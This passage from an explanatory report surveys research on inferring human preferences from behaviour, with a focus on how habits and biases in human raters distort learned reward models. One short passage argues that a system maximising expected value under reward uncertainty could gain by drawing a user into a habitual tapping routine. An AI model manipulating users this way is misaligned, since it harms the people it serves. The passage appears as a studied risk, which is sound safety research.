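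Six seconds is a very short wait for something a person really wants. But the result doesn't establish that the lost sessions were harmful, because a short delay would also deter people from sessions they valued only slightly. The Danish teenagers reported no change in their satisfaction with social media or in their well-being, which suggests that the lost time had done them little good or harm.

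In *Just One More Clip*, Bao (2025) studied a streaming service that sells short dramas in episodes of about a minute. Bao inferred how much people planned to watch from the credit packages they chose, and found that they watched 23 more episodes than intended, or 82%, and overspent by $5.51. In Bao's model, a temptation lasts longer than an episode, so each new episode renews it before it has faded. The 2025 version of the paper estimates that a temptation lasts 6.6 minutes, but a later abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), gives 11.2. The 82% figure depends on treating a purchase as a plan. Someone who bought a small package to try a series and then liked it would appear to have lost control.

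### Valued use and unreliable wishes

People value much of their heavy use. In the American experiment, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and only 19% thought their phones made their lives worse. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy paper, estimates that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, but puts the benefit of a single large platform at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. These figures come from different methods, so the comparison is rough. Overuse also varies widely between people. The same researchers estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so a platform that discounted everyone's viewing time by a third would be wrong about both groups.

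Cutting back doesn't reliably make people happier either. In the 2020 experiment, the payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, and the limits had no clear effect. In a Chinese field experiment, *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), people who stopped using the video app Douyin for four weeks reported worse mental health than the control group. Another group, who kept the app but turned off its personalised recommendations, used it less afterwards and said they worked or studied more efficiently. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' view that a platform's value depends on how it selects content.

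People's stated preferences are also imperfect evidence. People may call their phone use excessive because they think they ought to, and even choices that bind them can mislead. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered contracts for going to the gym in an experiment with 1,248 people. Many signed up, but partly because they valued the contracts inconsistently or held wrong beliefs. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept limits for 12 weeks, and that those with tighter limits also reported more addiction and a stronger wish to cut back. Setting a limit can also change the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes experiments in which people who set themselves a limit spent more time on an app, unless the limit was very low.

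The American participants often overrode the limits they had set for themselves. The limits would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but actual use fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because of these overrides. Temptation explains most of the difference if participants were right when they set the limits, but if they were right to override them, the limits were too strict, perhaps because participants had underestimated how useful the app would be that day. Kleinberg and colleagues' model favours the first explanation by assumption, since it counts only system 2's preferences as real.

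The length of the wait before an override might help decide between the readings. The researchers varied it randomly: some participants could extend a limit at once, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. If temptation fades quickly, a person who still wants more time after the wait is probably making a considered choice. If Bao's estimate of about 11 minutes also held for social media, much of the temptation would remain after a two-minute wait, but it would usually be gone after twenty minutes.

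## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a preference from a habit

Kleinberg and colleagues count system 2's plan as what the user really wants. A critic could count the momentary override instead, and no record of app use would prove the critic wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out from that alone what the person wants.

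### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and habits. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that it reproduces everything the person does.

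They don't discuss annotators, so this section's applications to a rater are original to this report. For the invented rater who always picks the longer answer, a situation is a pair of answers and the policy is "pick the longer one". The theorem assumes the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict every label, so more labels can't help.

The theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. This is true because a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π will output π when given R.

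The labels are consistent even with the claim that the rater loves brevity. A reward for short answers, paired with a planner that always picks the long one, predicts all two hundred labels and every later one. The earlier proof about flattery kept the Boltzmann rule and moved weight between reward and bias along a single feature. Here the planner can be anything, so the labels don't rule out any reward function.

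Conversely, any planner that can produce the policy will do so under some reward function. So a developer who assumes a particular planner doesn't confirm that assumption by finding rewards that fit. Choices can contradict a reward model in one way. The model gives each answer a single score, so it can't fit a rater who reliably picks A over B, B over C and C over A. But it can easily fit a rater who always picks the longer answer.

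### Three explanations that fit perfectly

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs of a planner and a reward function that are compatible with any behaviour. They call these pairs degenerate because none is a plausible account of how people act.

| Planner | Reward for the longer answer | Reward for the shorter answer | What the rater wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: picks the longer answer whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
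| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | The longer answer |
| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | The shorter answer |

In the first case, these rewards would not train a chatbot to favour any particular length. In the second, they would train it to write as much as possible, and in the third, as little as possible.

Two of the pairs are plausible hypotheses about one narrow feature of one job. The indifferent planner is an extreme version of Miller and colleagues' value-free habit. The greedy planner is the Boltzmann rule with a very large beta, so a developer who fits an ordinary reward model to this rater's labels ends up close to the greedy pair. Only the anti-greedy rater seems absurd, and that is because of what we already believe about people.

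Regret measures the harm a wrong choice could do. It is the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward that the chosen policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy a system follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

Suppose a chatbot must give either a long or a short answer, and one is worth 1 to the user and the other −1, so the wrong choice has a regret of 2. If the chatbot gives the long answer with probability q, its expected regret is 2(1 − q) when the user wants the long answer and 2q when the user wants the short one. At least one of these is always 1 or more. Tossing a coin makes both equal to 1, which is the best guarantee available, and the rater's labels don't improve on it.

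This is a worst case over every possible reward function. A developer who finds some reward functions more plausible than others can do better on average, but must base that judgement on something other than the labels.

The ambiguity becomes more dangerous when a system can change the behaviour it learns from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that serving a user's present preferences is worth 0.5. The system could instead draw the user into a routine of tapping through easy content, which is worth 0.49 by those preferences. If the system assigns a 5% chance that the user really wants the tapping, and the routine would then be worth 1, its expected value is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.49, or about 0.52. A system that maximises expected value would therefore create the routine. Armstrong and Mindermann make this argument in general form, and add that the incentive is stronger when the person is not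 fully rational to begin with.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the theory.

A program that outputs a compatible planner and reward can output the policy in one more step, by applying the planner to the reward. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But the degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. A few extra instructions can turn a program for "pick the longer answer" into an indifferent planner with a reward of zero, or into a planner that chooses the highest reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the rater picks. The degenerate pairs are thus among the simplest explanations of the rater's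 behaviour.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite either. If we start with any sensible pair of planner and reward, flip the sign of every reward, and have the new planner flip the signs back before it plans, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by a couple of short instructions. The explanation that a rater hates thoroughness and judges perversely is therefore almost as simple as the explanation that the rater values thoroughness and judges fairly well.

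The remaining step, that a sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, is only a conjecture. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies, for instance why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also includes judgements that behaviour doesn't settle. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways.

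A sensible account of the rater's labels might combine a mild taste for detail, an instruction from a trainer, and a habit that took over after eighty comparisons. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program needed to express it. Twenty extra bits would make this account about a million times less likely than "wants whatever is longer", and no number of labels would change that ratio, because both accounts predict them equally well.

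The conjecture could be wrong. If the brain works by applying something like a planner to something like a reward, the shortest program for human behaviour might do the same, and the true pair would be about as simple as the degenerate ones. Even then, simplicity could not single out the true pair, because the degenerate pairs and the mirror image would be about equally simple.

The argument also depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is the single character 0, which would make it the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as flipping a sign or finding the highest reward take short programs, but they admit that defining "reasonable" is an open problem. This is a real gap in the theorem, but it is little use to a developer, who would have to know the right explanation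 already to design a language that favours it.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still ranks the degenerate pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex rules those pairs out, but a model could still spread the complexity between the two parts by treating the rater as indifferent on some pairs of answers and greedy on the rest.

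### What a second environment can settle

Inverse reinforcement learning is the field that infers reward functions from behaviour, and its researchers have long known that different rewards can predict the same actions. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as adding a constant to every reward. A more serious kind remains even for people who plan well. In a fixed environment, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", a number attached to each situation, however rich the data. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the rewards that nobody can tell apart as

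new reward = old reward + discount × expected potential of the next situation − potential of the current situation

where the discount is how much a reward one step later is worth now.

Suppose a student using a writing tool always presses a button that produces an outline, then writes an essay from it. The student may value only the essay. We can construct a second reward by giving "having an outline" a potential of 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. Under this new reward, pressing the button earns an extra 0.9, and whatever the student does next with the outline earns 1 less. That later loss is worth 0.9 when the student presses the button, so the two changes cancel. A student with the new reward therefore behaves the same as one who values only the essay, for as long as the tool works.

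If the button stops producing outlines, the later loss never comes. The student who values only the essay stops pressing, while the other keeps pressing for the 0.9. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching a person in two environments that work differently enough determines the reward up to a constant.

That proof assumes that the person plans well in both environments. Without that assumption, a student who keeps pressing a broken button may have a habit. Psychologists use almost the same experiment, contingency degradation, to detect habits, and they interpret continued pressing as habit because they assume that the animal was pressing for the food. De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, traces many of the field's difficulties to this kind of problem. If a habit is defined as an action that no goal causes, an experimenter has to show that no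 goal caused the action, which is hard.

Observing a person in more environments therefore reduces ordinary reward ambiguity but not the ambiguity between reward and planner, because the theorem applies to the old and new behaviour together. When a rater keeps picking longer answers under a new rubric, this helps the developer separate preference from habit only if the developer assumes that the rater wants to follow the rubric.

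### What economists assume

Armstrong and Mindermann call such a belief a normative assumption. It is a claim about what people want, or about what counts as approximately rational, that cannot be inferred from observation. They hope that a few modest assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from data.

Economists have spent decades working out which assumptions are sufficient to infer the unknowns in dynamic discrete choice models, which describe people making a series of choices with later consequences. Suppose a person faces ten situations with two actions in each. Their behaviour provides ten numbers, the log-odds of one action over the other in each situation, but the model has about 200 unknowns, most of them the person's beliefs about where each action leads.

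Rawat and Rust explain how economists infer rewards from observed choices. Economists often treat the discount factor as known, and they assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. They also pick one "anchor" action in each situation and assume its reward. In a study of people reading serial fiction, for example, the researchers set the reward for giving up on the story to zero. This leaves as many unknown rewards as observed log-odds, so economists can solve for the rewards.

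If the anchor is wrong, the rewards will be wrong even though the model fits perfectly. Rawat and Rust point out that a researcher can always get an exact fit by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. A rater who picks the longer answer 80% of the time would get rewards of −0.22 for the longer answer and −1.61 for the shorter one. The difference is 1.39, as it is under the Boltzmann rule, and it would be the same if the rater had never read either answer.

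Researchers can also assume the reward and infer the planner from behaviour. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so one research team treated that reward as known, estimated what the players believed about their serves, and attributed poor choices of serve to mistaken beliefs. Estimating a rater's beta from calibration data, as described earlier, works the same way.

Some conclusions don't require knowing the full reward. Every compatible pair predicts that the invented rater will pick the longer answer tomorrow, so a developer can forecast labels without solving the problem, but would have to solve it to know which answers are good. The economists' results mostly concern people who maximise expected reward. Rawat and Rust report relatively little work on people who don't, although one line of research accounts for the effort that attention takes and has applied this to comments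 on YouTube.

### Modelling a particular weakness

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) allows for only a few kinds of irrational planner. The people in its model choose by the Boltzmann rule, may have false beliefs, and may discount delayed rewards in a way that makes their preferences reverse as a temptation gets closer. Only some of them foresee these reversals. A program estimates their preferences, beliefs and discounting together from a few observed actions.

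In one example, a person takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop along the way. Someone who only wanted a doughnut would have gone to another branch closer to the start. The person seems to have wanted the cafe and failed to foresee the temptation. In another example, a person heads to the cafe by a longer route that avoids the shop.

The program was then given three outings by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and reached the cafe once, by the longer route. It gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. A version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. Both figures are close to 50%, so the example is better evidence that the less frequent choice can be the preferred one than that three outings are enough to show which choice is preferred.

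Background knowledge made a large difference. The 120 people who had already watched the same figure go to the cafe twice rated temptation as the best explanation for the stop at the doughnut shop. Participants who had no such history and didn't know what the person knew about the shops more often suggested that the person was unaware of the nearer branch or liked the second branch better.

Evans and colleagues avoid the theorem's result because their short list of planners contains no indifferent or anti-greedy one. They also treat the value of an outcome before discounting as the person's true preference, a normative assumption much like Kleinberg and colleagues' choice of system 2. Most of their evidence for a conflict came from the detour. A rater comparing two answers cannot take a detour unless the developer provides one, for instance through the commitment settings described earlier.

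Even with the right model of temptation, we may not be able to infer what is best for a person from their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of people who discount non-exponentially generally doesn't contain enough information about their reward to identify the best policy for them.

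### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a person's planner with a neural network. They first assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. This isn't sufficient, because a person who minimises the opposite reward would also be consistent across tasks. They therefore also assumed either that the system knows the person's reward on some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. They built in the second of these assumptions by first training the network to imitate a perfect planner.

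They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated person moving around small grids with walls and rewards. Some kinds were optimal, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. Half of the 12 also had random noise in their choices. The system inferred a reward function from 8,000 demonstrations, and the researchers measured how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward.

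| Treatment of the planner | Share of the possible reward, on average |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learned, with the reward known for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks | 90% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86% |
| Learned from scratch | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. In new grids with the walls moved, the network that learned from scratch predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves, compared with 64% for the network that started from a perfect planner. Yet acting on the rewards it inferred for that person earned only 3% of what was possible, compared with 88% for the other network. It had learned a planner and a reward that together predicted the person's moves well, so its accuracy in new grids did not reveal that the reward was wrong.

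Shah and colleagues tested only on simulated people, not on human data. Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but the neural network was itself a poor planner. When the simulated person acted optimally, an exact planning method recovered 98% of the reward and the network about 87%. They conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the gain from flexibility, at least with the networks of 2019.

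The version with known rewards is easier to adapt to annotation. A developer could mix in pairs where the shorter answer is correct and the longer one is wrong, measure how often each rater still picks the longer one, and use the result to correct the other labels. The correction assumes that the habit is equally strong on questions of taste. Shah and colleagues doubt that people have the same biases across tasks. The mice also give a reason for doubt, since they pressed a lever out of habit while still checking sensibly for food.

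### How people recognise a habit

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. Gershman and colleagues provide some evidence of what these assumptions are.

In the shortcut experiment described earlier, few observers expected the figure to keep to its old route. The researchers then showed everyone that it had, and asked why. Habit, routine or something similar appeared in 43% of explanations after two repetitions and 57% after eight. People seem more ready to cite habit after an action has defeated an obvious purpose than to predict habitual behaviour beforehand.

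The wording of the question also matters. When the researchers told 51 people that a commuter named Bob might form a habit, the estimated chance that he would miss the shortcut rose with the number of days he had commuted, but was still clearly below one half after 20 days. When they asked 33 other people the same question without mentioning habit, the number of days made no significant difference.

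Later experiments used a more ordinary action. In the scenario, a new employee knows that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. Participants rated which way he would turn it, from 0 for definitely the wrong way to 100 for definitely the right way. The average rating was 83 when the knobs in his home turned clockwise and 41 when they turned counter-clockwise.

Participants also considered speed and distraction. If the knobs at home turned the wrong way, the average rating was 33 when the employee acted at once and 64 when he hesitated. Across both kinds of home, the average was 54 when he was preoccupied with a meeting and 67 when his mind was clear. Haste and distraction are roughly the conditions that make real people rely less on planning, so the folk theory of habit resembles the scientific one.

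Participants also treated habit as a partial excuse. In another version, the employee turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague for the day. Participants rated his blame at 48 out of 100 if his knobs at home explained the mistake and 69 if they didn't. In the first case, 32 of 41 people attributed the mistake to habit, and only one thought he had wanted to trap the colleague. Distraction lowered blame from 49 to 39. Speed had no effect on blame, perhaps because someone who hesitates and still turns the knob the wrong way also seems to be acting from habit.

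### Whether folk judgement can supply the assumption

Hardly anyone wants to trap a colleague on their first day, so observers of the employee in the doorknob story hold the reward fixed and look for a fault in the planner. The rater who picks long answers is harder to interpret because it is ordinary to want a detailed answer. Observers would probably recognise a habit if the rater chose an answer that was longer only because it repeated a paragraph. They would have much less evidence to distinguish a habit from a preference if the longer answer contained extra examples.

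People are therefore good at excluding absurd explanations. They would reject the idea that a rater hates long answers but always picks them, which choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't rule out. But nothing in these experiments suggests that people can tell whether a rater's leaning is, say, 60% taste and 40% habit.

We also do not know how accurately people judge whether others are acting from habit. Gershman and colleagues did not measure how often a real commuter would miss the shortcut, though they suspect that people attribute habit too rarely. Other research also suggests a bias towards seeing intentions. *Control blindness* describes a demonstration in which a volunteer moved a pen to keep a knot in some rubber bands over a dot. The pen left a pattern on the page as a side effect, and observers thought the volunteer had meant to draw it. An AI system that learned to interpret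 raters from judgements like these would tend to mistake habits for preferences, as the Boltzmann rule does.

This affects how researchers test their methods. Evans and colleagues compared their program's inferences with those people made from the same outings, and they list finding an alternative to that standard as a priority. Agreement with human observers shows that a program shares their assumptions, but not whether the person on the map really preferred the cafe. The example is invented, so the only answer to that question is the one the researchers chose.

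Speed is ambiguous evidence, even to human observers. Participants in the doorknob experiment associated quick action with habit, but Gershman and colleagues cite other studies in which observers took a quick decision as a sign of confidence. An annotator's quick response could likewise reflect either habit or confidence.

Evidence about how a person reached a choice can help show what they wanted when the choice alone can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds strong cards at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She would reach the same call by a different calculation in each case. To use that difference, an observer has to know what the steps of the calculation mean, which is difficult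 to work out when they take place in a human brain.

Some facts about annotation are easier to infer from behaviour. A log could record whether a rater scrolled to the end of both answers before choosing. A developer who sees that the rater never displayed most of the shorter answer can conclude that the choice wasn't a comparison of the two. That conclusion also assumes that people can't judge text they haven't seen, but few would dispute this. The developer could use the log to identify labels to set aside, but not to learn which answer the rater would have preferred after reading both.

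## What happens when the rater model is wrong, approximate or right

A developer who can't infer a rater's planner from the labels has to assume one, and the assumption will never fit a real person exactly. Researchers have mostly studied the effects of this mismatch with simulated people, because they can set a simulated person's reward and biases and then check what an observer infers.

### A wrong model can be worse than none

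In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) placed simulated people in 20 small random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations gave a reward, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. An observer watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and calculated how likely each reward function was.

The researchers simulated biased people by taking the equation that a perfect planner uses to value actions and altering one part at a time. Some simulated people chose with Boltzmann noise. Others overestimated their control over chance events, were too optimistic or pessimistic, weighed losses and gains unequally, cared only about the best moment of an experience, or were short-sighted in one of several ways. Habit was not among the biases, because every simulated person worked out the consequences of their actions, even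 if badly.

Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the true reward. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer gave each reward a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of 4.16. When the observer treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, its log loss could end up higher than if it had not watched the person at all.

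An observer with a wrong model of the rater can end up worse off, because each new choice counts as more evidence for the wrong conclusion. In an invented example, a developer thinks it equally likely that a rater values extra length at 1, 0 or −1, and assumes a beta of 1. The rater doesn't care about length but picks the longer answer ten times in a row out of habit. Under the Boltzmann rule, those ten choices have a probability of 4.4% if the rater likes length and 0.1% if the rater doesn't care. The developer's probability that the rater doesn't care falls from 33% to about 2%, and further labels will lower it more.

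A rater model can help even when it is only approximately right. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness also worked better than ignoring short-sightedness. This is encouraging for habit models, whose parameters would be hard to estimate for each annotator, but nobody has run the same comparison with habits.

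### Why a known bias can reveal more than rationality

When the observer knew the exact bias, it often learned more about the reward from biased people than from rational ones. Given enough data, this was true for at least one strength of every kind of bias except the unequal weighing of gains and losses.

The explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much seeing someone's behaviour reduces uncertainty about their reward. It is zero if the person would behave the same way under every reward. A perfect planner who starts beside a dangerous hole may move away from it whichever of two prizes is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, so the observer learns which prize is larger.

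Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into the same gap under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing about which reward they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, and otherwise merged. After watching them, the observer typically assigned the true reward a probability of about 50%, up from 25%.

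Boltzmann noise can be informative for the same reason. A perfectly consistent rater always picks the better of two answers, whether it is slightly better or far better. A rater with a beta of 1 picks it 62% of the time when the difference is 0.5, 73% when it is 1 and 88% when it is 2. An observer who knows beta can therefore estimate the size of the difference from how often the rater picks the worse answer.

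A value-free habit is different because it doesn't depend on the reward. The next calculation is original to this reference. For a choice between two answers, the information one label gives about the reward term is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the longer answer. This is largest at p = 0.5, when the rater is equally likely to choose either answer. For the repeating rater described earlier, whose reward term is 0.5, a developer would need about 1.2 times as many labels at a habit weight of 1 as with no habit, and more than six times as many at a weight of 3, to estimate the reward term equally well. Modelling the habit correctly can remove the error it causes, but the developer would need these extra labels even if they knew the habit exactly.

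### How close the model has to be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that without further assumptions, a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They prove that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a person can differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation and still lead the observer to infer a reward that is badly wrong.

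Their example is a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a low reward parameter should prefer low numbers. This person does, but also greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that this barely changes the person's overall behaviour. But if the observer happens to see only the number 1, the observer concludes that the person strongly prefers high numbers.

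Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions that the observer sees. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a choice between two answers, which has no narrow interval where a bias could go unnoticed. But a strong habit causes a related problem. It makes raters almost certain to choose one answer, and large differences in log-odds then barely change the labels.

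The more hopeful result depends on two assumptions. The data must identify the reward, and the probability of each choice must be "log-concave" in the reward. Roughly, log-concavity means that once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Simple navigation problems can violate this, for instance when going up is the best move for low and high values of a prize but not for those in between. Under these assumptions,

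expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × model error

The model error measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the true ones. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, calculated at the person's true reward. The constant c is smaller when choices respond less to changes in reward.

Hong and colleagues did not apply the bound to habit, but the rater with a reward term of 0.5 and a habit weight of 1 can serve as an example. This rater picks the longer answer 72% of the time, while the Boltzmann rule predicts 62%, which gives a model error of about 0.02. If reward terms lie between −1 and 1, c is about 0.105, and the bound allows an error of up to 0.62. The developer would estimate the reward term at 0.94, so the actual error is 0.44. The bound is weak here because it allows an error larger than the reward term itself, but it shrinks as the model improves.

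The developer can't calculate the bound from the labels, because the model error depends on the true reward. A model can fit the labels perfectly and still give the wrong reward, as in the flattery example. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by explicitly assuming that the reward is identifiable.

In their experiments, the reward error fell as the model of the person came closer to the person's behaviour, whether the simulated people misjudged the physics of a task, were short-sighted, or were still learning. The researchers also recorded 10 people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and used its behaviour as the data. As the observer's model moved from near-perfect play towards the network's play, the observer's estimates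 of where the player wanted to land improved steadily. This is useful evidence about real mistakes, but it comes from only one game and 10 players.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion than Hong and colleagues. They set out exactly which departures from an assumed model keep the reward error below a given threshold, and find that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. The two papers are consistent, since Hong and colleagues also found large errors before they added their assumptions. The papers differ on how often real behaviour meets such assumptions, and nobody has checked this for habitual raters.

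Using a better model also requires a way to obtain it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes between learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and learning both at once from the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues found the first approach difficult in practice, and the impossibility theorem covers the second.

### Modelling consistency without naming the bias

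A developer may be able to allow for habit-like behaviour without knowing its cause. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. If the observer knows that the person wants the shortest walk, the ordinary Boltzmann rule predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's deviation as an independent error. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the rule to whole policies. They assume that a person is more likely to have a good policy than a bad one, but keeps whichever one they have.

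In an invented example, the person's usual route initially has an 88% chance of being B and a 12% chance of being A, and people take their usual route 90% of the time. After one day on route A, the chance that A is the usual route rises to 55%. After two days it is 92%, and after four it is over 99%.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook soup together. The ordinary Boltzmann rule predicted people's moves no better than chance in any of the three kitchens. The policy version did almost as well as a network trained on far more human play, and adapted to each player within a game of under three minutes. Laidlaw and Dragan gave both versions the reward in advance. They expect the policy version to help infer rewards too, but leave that to later work.

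This reference's own extension of the idea to raters would change how much evidence a long run of labels provides. Under the ordinary rule, two hundred choices of the longer answer count as two hundred separate pieces of evidence that the rater likes length, but if the rater chose a policy once and then stuck to it, they count as only one. If a taste for length makes "always pick the longer answer" 2.7 times as likely as a distaste for it does, then the odds that the rater likes length rise by a factor of 2.7, whether the run has twenty labels or two thousand, and the developer would remain suitably unsure of the rater's taste. But this model describes a lasting leaning, and unlike the lagged-choice model, it does not allow for a habit that grows out of the choices themselves.

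### Fitting beta to the person

The simplest alternative is to keep the Boltzmann rule and choose beta more carefully. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) had simulated people pursue a few rewards that the observer already knew. They fitted beta to this calibration feedback, then used it to infer an unknown reward from 1,000 candidates in small grid worlds. When the simulated people chose noisily, the fitted beta worked much better than a beta of 1 and almost as well as the true beta.

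Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating beta did more harm than underestimating it. If a rater slips and picks an answer that is worse by 2, an observer who assumes a beta of 1 gives that choice a probability of 12% under the true reward. An observer who assumes a beta of 5 gives it less than 0.005%, so a single slip almost rules out the true reward. If the rater never slips, the true reward remains among the best explanations whichever beta the observer assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend a low guess when beta is uncertain. This advice matters most when the scale of the rewards is fixed in advance, as it was in their experiments but is not in an ordinary reward model.

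Fitting beta also helped with some people who were not Boltzmann-rational at any beta. It reduced the harm from short-sightedness and from a focus on the best moment of an experience, but not from optimism. The best beta for an optimist varied from one reward to another, so a value fitted on the calibration tasks didn't carry over. Even where fitting helped, an observer who knew the true bias often did far better. With extreme short-sightedness, the Boltzmann rule could match the behaviour well, but many different rewards matched it about equally, so a close fit didn't identify the true reward.

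In a small test with seven people, fitting beta helped the observer learn more from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference to what the observer learned from comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. Annotators judging long chatbot answers may be less accurate than people comparing paths on a grid.

This example, which is original to this reference, shows how a habit of picking longer answers affects a fitted beta. A rater has a true beta of 1, and habit adds 1 to the log-odds of picking the longer answer. The developer calibrates with pairs in which one answer is better by exactly 1, and the longer answer is the better one half the time. The rater picks the better answer 88% of the time when it is longer and 50% of the time when it is shorter. That averages to 69%, so the fitted beta is 0.80.

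The developer then uses the rater's other labels to estimate how much quality and length are worth. Lowering beta from 1 to 0.80 multiplies both estimates by 1.25. The extra length is still worth as much as one unit of quality, so the reward model ranks every pair of answers as before. Fitting beta is more useful when the developer combines several raters. A rater who always picks the longer answer would be right on exactly half of the calibration pairs and get a beta of zero, which removes that rater's labels from the fit. If all the raters share a milder habit, lowering their betas together doesn't remove its effect.

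### A separate beta for each label

Horter and colleagues go further and give each label its own beta. A language model acts as a bias detector. It reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The beta for that label is then

beta = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply beta falls around it. In the larger of their two experiments, t was 0.4 and k was 30. A label with a D of 0.3 gets a beta of about 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets about 0.05, so the method comes close to deleting the labels that it suspects.

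The main test used about 29,000 questions covering 29 cognitive biases, each with one sound answer and one biased answer. The researchers generated the labels themselves, without annotators, producing three for the biased answer to every one for the sound answer. They trained a reward model and then a language model on these labels. The table shows how often the trained language model gave the sound answer, for this mix of labels and two others.

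| Biased labels for each sound label | Beta fixed at 1 | Beta set for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time. With the three-to-one labels, setting beta to other fixed values or to random values also left this rate below 2%. The adjustment barely affected the model's score on a separate test of truthfulness. A second experiment had results in the same direction, but it used only 21 test questions.

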